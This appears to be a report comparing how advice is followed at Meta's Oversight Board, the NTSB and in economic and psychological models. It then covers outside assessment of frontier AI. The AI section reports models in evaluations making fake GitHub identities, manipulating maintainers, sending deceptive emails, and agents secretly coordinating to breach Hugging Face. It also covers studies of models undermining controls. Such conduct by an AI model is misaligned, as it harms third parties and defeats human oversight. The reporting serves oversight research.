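| Type of recommendation, December 2023 | Share of those implemented fully or partly, with proof | Share of those in progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change or clarify the rules | 51% | 28% |
| Change how Meta enforces them | 29% | 47% |
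| Publish more information | 20% | 25% |

Outsiders can check whether Meta has changed a written rule, but they can't see most of what happens inside its moderation systems. Changes to enforcement also tend to be harder to make than changes to wording, and to matter more to ordinary users. If a count gives every recommendation equal weight, Meta will therefore look more compliant when the Oversight Board asks for more changes to wording.

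Delay can also be hard to tell from refusal. Just over half of Meta's first responses were only "somewhat comprehensive" by the Board's standard, because they gave no timetable. In January 2021 the Board first asked Meta to align the rules of Facebook and Instagram. Nearly three years later Meta had not done so, and a count at that point would have listed the recommendation as in progress. Meta made the change in 2024 or early 2025.

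The Board has tried to measure how a few of its recommendations affected users. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely, "martyr") to people it had designated as dangerous, but it relaxed this rule on the Board's advice. Widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%. The figure compares the months before and after the change, when war in Gaza and Lebanon could also have affected how often people used the word. It is still better evidence than a promise from Meta, because it concerns what people could post.

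#### The responses of 2026

Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta's public list shows 21 more answers between January and 5 June 2026. Of these 21 recommendations, Meta promised to implement four in full and nine in part, described four as work it already did, said it would assess three, and refused one. It had not marked any of them complete by June.

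The recommendation Meta refused was for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content, covering labels, the origin of images and users' duty to disclose their use of AI. The Board made it together with six others on similar subjects, and Meta accepted none of those six in full. Four months after Meta's reply, the Board ordered the removal of the two deepfakes.

Meta refused one of the 21 recommendations, a lower rate than the 46 of 315 in the Board's count, but the labels are Meta's own and it may still refuse the three it is assessing. Several of the recommendations it answered in June 2025 were still listed as under assessment a year later, including one to remove the term "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct.

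#### The decisions that Meta did not refer

Meta made its most important policy change of recent years without consulting the Board. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and allowed some speech it had previously treated as hateful. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* reports that the announcement blindsided the Board. In April, according to Dawn (2025), the Board criticised Meta for hastily replacing fact-checkers with user-written notes and asked it to study how well the notes worked.

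The FDA's referrals have the same problem, but Meta has a stronger motive than the FDA to avoid advice because its own business is at stake. By not asking, Meta avoided the risk of having to choose publicly between dropping the plan and overriding its advisers.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's creation, told Platformer that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, once thought the Board was both the right thing to do and in his interest. Technology companies felt more vulnerable to US regulators then. US law largely shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so the threat of new regulation and bad publicity was among the main reasons to listen to the Board. Platformer argues that the threat has receded under President Trump.

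Meta also pays for the Board through a trust, and cannot take back money it has already committed. Klonick thinks this funding still makes members less willing to push back, since some would not want to lose "a very nice paycheck". Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company added enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, based on unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts and may stop paying after 2028. Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions to the Board had also slowed.

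Smaller budgets, fewer referrals and a major decision made without consultation suggest that Meta may now care less about the Board's advice. None of these would lower the rate at which Meta agrees with the Board, and formal refusals have not risen sharply.

### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them, but it cannot make anyone follow its advice. It addresses each recommendation to whoever is best placed to act, including government agencies, manufacturers, operators, labour unions and trade groups, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It issued more than 130 new recommendations in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*.

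The NTSB keeps a recommendation open until it judges that the recipient has done enough or that further effort is pointless. This usually takes several years. According to AIN's *NTSB* (2007), an article in the aviation press, the agency had issued more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967, and recipients had implemented 82% of them. Another 989 were still open, about a third on aviation and a third on highways.

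If the 82% refers to all the recommendations, recipients had implemented about 9,900 of the roughly 11,100 closed ones, or 89%. If it refers only to closed recommendations, the rate is 82%. Either figure is much higher than the Oversight Board's, but both are almost 20 years old and cover four decades, during which the rate could have varied a lot.

#### Who complied, and who checked

The total also mixes companies with public bodies, and agencies may find the advice harder to follow. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis of aviation recommendations, found that some remained unresolved for years and that recipients never adopted others, even as more people died in accidents. Experts told InvestigateTV that recipients, particularly government agencies, have to weigh the safety benefit against cost and competing priorities. An agency may also need to write a new regulation, whereas a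 company can often change its own equipment or training.

The NTSB closed eight recommendations from its 2019–2020 "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements and was satisfied with the response to five. One of the five was addressed to a company, Colonial Pipeline, according to the trade publication ISHN. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called another of the eight, on highway safety, a "lost opportunity" because the recipient's action was unacceptable. Individual cases like these do not show how companies generally respond to outside advice.

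Records from the US Chemical Safety Board might provide a better test of how companies behave. The board investigates accidents at chemical plants and sends many of its recommendations to the firms that run them. Comparing the closed recommendations it made to companies with those it made to regulators would show whether the two groups respond differently, provided the comparison accounted for how much each recommendation cost to carry out.

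The NTSB decides whether a response is good enough, which is a stronger check than letting the recipient decide, but the evidence often comes from the recipient. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines its two most favourable outcomes by what the "response by recipient indicates". A company could therefore report a new training programme truthfully and have the recommendation closed, even if its staff later ignored the training. The NTSB also accepts "alternate" action that differs from what the investigators proposed. This is sensible, since an airline may know a cheaper way to remove the same hazard, but it means that more recommendations count as followed than if the NTSB strictly compared advice with action.

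#### Pressure after an accident

The NTSB usually makes a recommendation after an accident has shown that the danger is real. People may have died, the press has covered the accident, and the company knows that a second one with the same cause would be much harder to defend. Regulators can also turn a recommendation into a rule, which gives companies a reason to act early, while they can still choose how.

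The law adds only limited pressure on companies. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, but private firms have no such duty. Federal law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. An injured passenger's lawyers could still try to show, from other evidence, that a company knew about a hazard and failed to fix it.

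### Refusal, delay and proof

The NTSB's rate and the Oversight Board's are closer than they first appear. Meta had implemented 47% of the Board's closed recommendations with published proof, or 68% (154 of 226) including those it says it implemented without publishing proof. The higher figure is the fairer comparison with the NTSB's 82% to 89%, since the NTSB also relies on what recipients tell it. The remaining gap could reflect the greater pressure after a fatal accident, the inclusion of public bodies, or the decades some NTSB recipients have had to comply.

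Meta and the recipients of NTSB advice can delay instead of refusing. A company can agree with a recommendation, start work and still be working on it years later, without having to defend a decision to reject it. A trial sponsor has much less room to delay. If its committee advises stopping because patients are being harmed, continuing treatment amounts to refusing, and the ethics committee, the investigators and eventually the FDA can see that the trial is still running.

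The three systems differ most in what happens when the company disagrees. A monitoring committee can go to people who can suspend the trial, and a regulator may make the NTSB's advice compulsory. The Oversight Board can only publish another opinion, and the company it criticises decides the board's future funding.

Access to information doesn't follow the same order. Monitoring committees see the full results, usually before the sponsor does, while the Oversight Board has to negotiate for internal data that Meta sometimes withholds for privacy or security reasons, or does not collect. AstraZeneca's committee had all the data but could not stop the company from announcing a figure the committee considered outdated. The company lowered the figure only after the disagreement became public.

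## Why a decision-maker follows advice it could ignore

Whether a decision-maker follows advice depends partly on how much it believes the advice and partly on what it would gain or lose by acting on it. Economists have modelled both, while psychologists have mostly measured belief, in laboratory experiments with individuals.

### A release rule

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a product that may be dangerous. Let B be the company's gain from releasing it, p the chance that it is dangerous, and H the harm the company itself would bear if it were. Releasing the product pays if:

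B > p × H

The company releases the product if p is below the threshold B/H. For a company that would gain $20 million from the release and lose $100 million if the product proved dangerous, the threshold is 20%.

H counts only the harm that falls on the company. If the damage is still $100 million but customers and bystanders bear $60 million of it, H drops to $40 million and the threshold rises to 50%. In this section, a company that pays for all the damage is "liable" and one that pays for only part is "sheltered".

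An outside reviewer examines 1,000 such products, of which 100 are dangerous. The reviewer flags 90% of the dangerous products and 15% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 135 | 225 |
| Cleared | 10 | 765 | 775 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Before the review, each product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A flag raises this to 40% (90 of 225), and a clearance lowers it to 1.3% (10 of 775).

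The liable company withholds the flagged products, because 40% is above its threshold of 20%, and releases the rest. The sheltered company releases everything, because 40% is below its threshold of 50%. It would have done the same without a review, yet its decisions match the reviewer's advice in 77.5% of cases. All of that agreement is due to chance, so Cohen's kappa would be zero.

The review is worth an average of $4.5 million per product to the liable company. Without it, the company would release all 1,000 products and make $10 billion after paying for the harm. With it, the company releases 775 products and makes $14.5 billion. The sheltered company gains nothing from the review's findings because no finding would change its decision. If it pays for a review anyway, it must want something else, such as good publicity.

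A more accurate review could change the sheltered company's decision. If the reviewer flagged only 5% of safe products, a flagged product would have a 67% chance of being dangerous, and the company would withhold it.

### The cost of an override

A company that releases a product against advice may have to publish its reasons, or may lose customers' trust as soon as it announces the release. If the product causes harm, the company may also have to pay larger damages because it had been warned.

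The sheltered company gains an average of $4 million by releasing a flagged product, because it gains $20 million but has a 40% chance of losing $40 million. An immediate cost of more than $4 million would therefore make it withhold the product. A penalty that applies only if the product proves dangerous would have to exceed $10 million, since the company has a 40% chance of paying it. Either measure raises the company's agreement with the review from 77.5% to 100% and reduces the number of dangerous products it releases from 100 to 10, but the company also withholds 135 safe products.

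The cost needed to change the decision rises with the value of the product. If release were worth $35 million to the sheltered company, an immediate cost would have to exceed $19 million. A duty to explain might therefore stop a company from overriding advice on a minor product but not on its most valuable one.

Penalties for overriding can also make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss after taking a risk against advice and being wrong. One example is a judge who releases a defendant despite a recommendation to jail, only for the defendant to commit a crime. As the extra loss grows, the judge follows the recommendation more often but makes less use of what the judge alone knows about the defendant. In extreme cases, the decisions are worse than they would have been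 with no recommendation.

The liable company could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose further tests after a flag lower the chance of danger from 40% to 10%. Releasing the product is then worth $10 million on average, but the company will withhold it if an override costs $15 million. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the decision-maker would weigh the two kinds of error correctly without the penalty. The liable company would, so a penalty can only worsen its decisions, but it can improve those of the sheltered company, which ignores most of the harm.

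Advisers can reduce the damage by admitting when they are unsure. In a worked example by McLaughlin and Spiess, letting the adviser answer "don't know" improves decisions, partly because a decision-maker who gets that answer doesn't have to fear overriding a recommendation.

#### Evidence from bail hearings

Kentucky's courts provide some evidence that recommendations change incentives as well as beliefs. Judges already had access to a computer's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state began recommending against money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk ones, for which the recommendation did not change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases.

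Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the predictions and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the high-risk cut-off. The risk calculation had not changed, so better information is an unlikely explanation. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a release that went wrong if they had followed an official recommendation.

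In the release rule, favourable advice lowers H, so it can make a decision-maker bolder even if it contains nothing new. A company might release a doubtful product after a clean review partly because it could point to the review if something went wrong.

Other research on bail suggests that discouraging overrides may sometimes do little harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But bail algorithms predict the same few outcomes in many similar cases, whereas an advisory committee may be judging the first drug of its kind, so the committee's advice may deserve less deference.

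Public scrutiny also doesn't ensure that officials use advice well. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Release decisions returned to normal soon after the election, and the rates at which defendants reoffended or missed court changed little. The researchers concluded that this kind of scrutiny would not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

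### When the adviser wants something different

In the example so far, the reviewer reports honestly. But a reviewer who thinks the sheltered company takes too many risks has a reason to exaggerate, for instance by reporting a 40% risk as 60%. A company that expects exaggeration will discount the reviewer's warnings, even accurate ones.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information an adviser can convey despite this problem. In their model, the adviser knows the truth and can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check it. The decision-maker then acts, knowing what the adviser wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that, under further assumptions, advice is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected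 errors in part of the proof, but the theorem itself was right.

In a standard example, danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the decision-maker wants precautions that match it exactly. The adviser wants precautions 10 points stricter. Exact reports would not be credible, because the adviser would gain by adding 10 to each one. But the adviser can credibly report whether danger is below or above 30. The decision-maker then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. If danger is exactly 30, the adviser wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. It prefers 15 when danger is lower and 65 when danger is higher.

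As the gap between the two sides widens, the adviser can credibly distinguish fewer levels of danger.

| Gap between what the two sides want | Levels the adviser can credibly distinguish |
|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 (the advice is uninformative) |

A yes-or-no vote needs only two levels, so it can remain informative when a detailed risk score would not be credible.

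The problem is smaller when the decision-maker can check the advice. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Advice on drug trials is closer to the second case, since the FDA and its committee see largely the same results. A committee member's bias can affect advice more on judgements that nobody can verify, such as whether a benefit is worth a risk.

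#### Taking advice or handing over the decision

If biased advice loses so much information, the decision-maker might do better to let the adviser decide. An adviser with the final say uses everything they know but chooses what they prefer, which may not be what the decision-maker prefers. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that handing over the decision is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

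In the example with a 10-point gap, handing the decision to the adviser makes precautions 10 points too strict every time. If the decision-maker keeps control and listens to the advice, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18 points. Deciding with no advice gives a typical error of about 29 points, so handing over the decision is better until the gap reaches that size. Beyond that, the decision-maker does better deciding alone because the advice is no longer informative, so keeping control and listening to the advice is never the best choice in this example.

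Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the adviser's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

Yet the FDA and most companies take advice and keep control. One reason is that they know things their advisers don't, whereas in Dessein's model the adviser is better informed. Another is that a company's interests can differ greatly from an outside reviewer's, since the reviewer loses no sales when a product stays off the market. Meta's arrangement with the Oversight Board roughly fits the theory. The company gave up control over individual posts, where losing a dispute does it little harm, but kept control over its rules.

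Deimen and Szalay (2017) add a qualification for experts who choose what to investigate. An expert with the final say learns what they need for their own preferred choice, but one who has to persuade someone else may also investigate what matters to that person. In some situations, this makes asking for advice better than handing over the decision. An FDA committee has less of this freedom because the agency sets the question and supplies most of the evidence.

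### How much weight people give to advice

These models assume that decision-makers draw the right conclusions from what they hear. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to estimate a number, showing them someone else's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance towards the other estimate that they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

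The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance a person moves from their first estimate toward the adviser's. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a person who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and whose adviser suggests 1830. If the person's final answer is 1880, they have moved 25 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.33. Averaging the two dates would have put them within two years of the correct answer, 1869.

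Yaniv asked 30 students to date 15 historical events. The advice came at random from 50 answers other students had given to the same question, and participants earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Participants and advisers were about equally accurate, so giving the advice a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable, but participants gave it a mean weight of 0.27. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

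Even so, the advice reduced the average error from 56 years to 45. Giving it the extra weight would have reduced the error by only a few per cent more, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people could tell good advice from poor but tended to discount both relative to their own opinion. Three studies measured how much weight people gave advice, and a fourth measured how much they were willing to pay for it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists the paper among several in which the mean weight given to advice was typically about 0.3.

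More recent evidence puts the average somewhat higher. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found a mean weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true figure may be lower, because studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the literature. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

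In the release example, this difference could change a decision. Suppose the liable company estimates a 10% risk and the reviewer reports 40%. If the company gives the reviewer's estimate a weight of 0.3, its own estimate rises to 19%, just below its threshold, and it releases the product. With a weight of 0.39, its estimate rises to 21.7%, and it withholds the product. So even a company that bears all the harm can override a sound warning because it trusts its own opinion too much.

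#### What raises or lowers the weight

The adviser's apparent quality matters most. Bailey and colleagues found that participants gave advice a mean weight of 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The actual accuracy of the advice had no clear separate effect, though the researchers could code accuracy for only about a third of the results. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer.

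*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 papers and found that people rely more on advice when the task is difficult, when they have paid for the advice, or when several advisers agree. They rely on it less when they feel confident or powerful, or have already formed an opinion. Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can lead some people to follow biased advice more closely, for instance because they take the disclosure as a sign of expertise or don't want to seem distrustful.

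Knowledge also makes people give less weight to advice. In Yaniv's first study, the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. In the second, the better-informed students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate but 0.17 to advice far from it. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but don't know the adviser's, and those who know more can recall more reasons.

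Whether a decision-maker follows advice also depends on the adviser's past mistakes. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people judge an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This could be a problem for a reviewer looking for rare dangers. In the release example, 60% of flagged products are safe, so a company that released them all would find that most of the warnings were false alarms, even though a flagged product is four times as likely to be dangerous as the average product.

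### From individual guesses to institutions

These experiments measure how advice changes beliefs, which corresponds to p in the release rule, but they reveal little about B or H. Participants earned money for accuracy and lost nothing by accepting a correct answer, whereas a company that accepts a correct warning may lose the income from a product. Participants also usually face no penalty for overriding advice, because they are anonymous and nobody will sue or criticise them for it.

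A weight of advice can't be converted into an agreement rate either. Suppose the FDA approves a drug if it sees at least a 50% chance that the benefits outweigh the risks. The staff put the chance at 70% and the committee at 40%. With a weight of 0.39, the staff move 39% of the way toward the committee's estimate, to 58%, and the agency approves the drug against the committee's advice. If the staff had started at 55%, they would have ended at 49% with the same weight, and the agency would have followed the advice.

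*In human–machine trust* repeats a warning by the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick that the mean weight people give to advice may create a false impression of steady compromise. Someone who ignores seven pieces of advice and fully adopts three has a mean weight of 0.3, as does someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice each time. An institution facing a yes-or-no decision often cannot compromise, and Kämmer and colleagues report weaker evidence that people discount advice in experiments where they chose between options.

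Some features of real institutions should make advice more persuasive than it is in the laboratory. FDA advisers are specialists who explain their reasons over hours of discussion, while most participants in Bailey and colleagues' data saw an anonymous estimate on a computer screen. If people discount advice because they don't know the adviser's reasons, they should discount it less at the FDA.

But other features should make the committee's advice less persuasive. FDA staff write their own assessment before the committee meets, and senior officials have power and expertise. Groups also discount advice more than individuals do, according to Kämmer and colleagues, perhaps because reaching a consensus strengthens their initial opinion. Bailey and colleagues excluded decisions by pairs and groups, so their average of 0.39 doesn't reflect this difference.

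Field research on organisations does little to settle which effects are stronger. Kämmer and colleagues identified 22 papers of this kind, but most are about when managers seek advice and from whom, and a typical study relies on what the managers remember. The papers provide much less information about whether the managers followed the advice.

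## What AI assessors may do, and what developers did with their findings

None of the outside assessors described here can stop a developer from releasing an AI model, and most don't advise on release. They report what a model can do or how it behaves, and the developer decides whether that is a reason to hold it back. Their influence is much harder to measure than that of the FDA's committees, because a finding that a model is good at hacking is not a vote against releasing it.

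### Voluntary review by the US government

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump told officials to set up a voluntary review of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

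An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order asks officials to assess the model, not to advise on its release. They may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to recommend anything, and developers have no duty to reply. The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing or approval scheme. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that a company may release a model even if federal evaluators haven't finished testing it.

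Developers may still feel pressure to take part. They sell their models to federal agencies, defence contractors, banks and hospitals, and Tech Times suggests that cooperating with the government's tests could make these customers trust them more. But a customer can usually see only that a company took part, not whether it acted on the results.

#### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details with developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they met the deadline. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date.

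Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions, whose accounts Nolan (2026) compiled in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are supposed to submit models that are almost ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration then review them, so no single agency is responsible for the result.

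The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

During the review, the government reportedly keeps the model in a high-security environment and limits its use by the developer's own employees. If so, a company that volunteers could lose up to a month's use of its best model, which is a reason not to volunteer. The rule would also address a gap, since a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it.

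On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. In their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the organisations accept that some parts may need to stay secret but argue that the standards and procedures should be public. They also warn that the review carries "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public".

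The order grants no such power. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that signed the letter, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Companies might delay a model because officials privately asked them to, even though the officials couldn't require it. Without the framework or any record of such requests, outsiders can't tell whether the review is advice or closer to a veto.

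#### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump published a second voluntary agreement, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*) and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards.

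A promise to undergo an audit is weaker than a promise to act on its results. The administration also hasn't explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The agreement's most visible result so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited it when announcing that they were letting outside assessors into their offices.

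### The two government testing bodies

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its role in the new review is unclear. Under the executive order, the NSA decides which models to cover. The order mentions the Commerce Department only as a body to consult, through the institute that houses the center, and even that was added late, according to BGR.

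CAISI also had little capacity. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also run CAISI. By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

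#### Doubts about CAISI's independence

Two reports in the autumn described closer White House control of CAISI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account in The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

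In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being close to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be true, since an adviser may gain a decision-maker's attention by giving up some independence. A rule like the FDA's, which stops managers from altering a final scientific review, would address part of the criticism, but it would do little good if CAISI didn't publish the reviews.

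#### The AI Security Institute

AISI is larger than CAISI and has continued to report findings, but it isn't a regulator either. When the British government founded AISI in 2023, its policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* stated that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any AI system as safe. The evaluations were meant to inform decisions by governments and companies.

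AISI depends on developers for early access to models, and in 2026 that access also depended on the US government. The Trump administration had asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. It dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting in the Telegraph. While the request stood, a developer that wanted a British assessment could have had to go against its own government.

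In July 2026, for example, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the tests don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use. AISI explained what happened and began improving its own controls. Nolan's account mentions no recommendation about whether either company should release or restrict its model.

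### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deception and sabotage, hoped to become an embedded assessor, so it had an interest in the argument. But an incident at OpenAI supports the argument, because a review just before release would have come after the damage. In May 2026, AI agents in a test involving an unreleased model started leaving notes for one another, shared partial exploits and divided up the work. They went on to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

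Advice is also less likely to change anything when testing happens late. By then the company may have announced a release date and promised the model to customers, so addressing a serious problem would mean giving up much more than it would have months earlier.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR assessed the risk during a set period and did not tie its conclusions to the release of a particular model.

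#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

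*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, but METR may then disclose that Anthropic did this and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

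The first report under this arrangement, on 5 November, was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

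That is a plausible reason, since a rival could copy whatever had sped up Anthropic's work. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when review by other experts would help most. The effect of redaction varies with the subject, though. METR said that in the spring exercise with four developers, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

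METR's earlier work for Anthropic offers some evidence that its comments have an effect. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which presented an argument about the danger of a model automating AI research. METR published its original review in May together with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report along the lines described in the update. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ, so readers can trace changes in METR's opinion, which few advisory systems allow. But Anthropic agreed to change its written case about a model's risks, which is far easier than withdrawing a model.

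#### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to give outside assessors the same kind of access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors study whether OpenAI's models pursue the goals their developers intended (alignment), as well as the company's safeguards and monitoring systems. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own report. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

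Two of the assessors have given details. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to influence how their successors turn out or undermine the systems meant to control them. The work covers training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

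These terms look more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that they fall short of the pledge, but he thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and may well have met its commitment under the White House accord. He notes that nobody forced the company to do this.

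In every arrangement in the table, the developer decides on release. The METR arrangement and the OpenAI pilots give assessors no formal say in that decision.

| Arrangement | Access before release | What the assessor provides | Who can publish the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners, if the developer agrees | A classified assessment of hacking abilities | The government, which has not published even the framework |
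| CAISI | If the developer agrees | Test findings | CAISI, which had stopped publishing by August 2026 |
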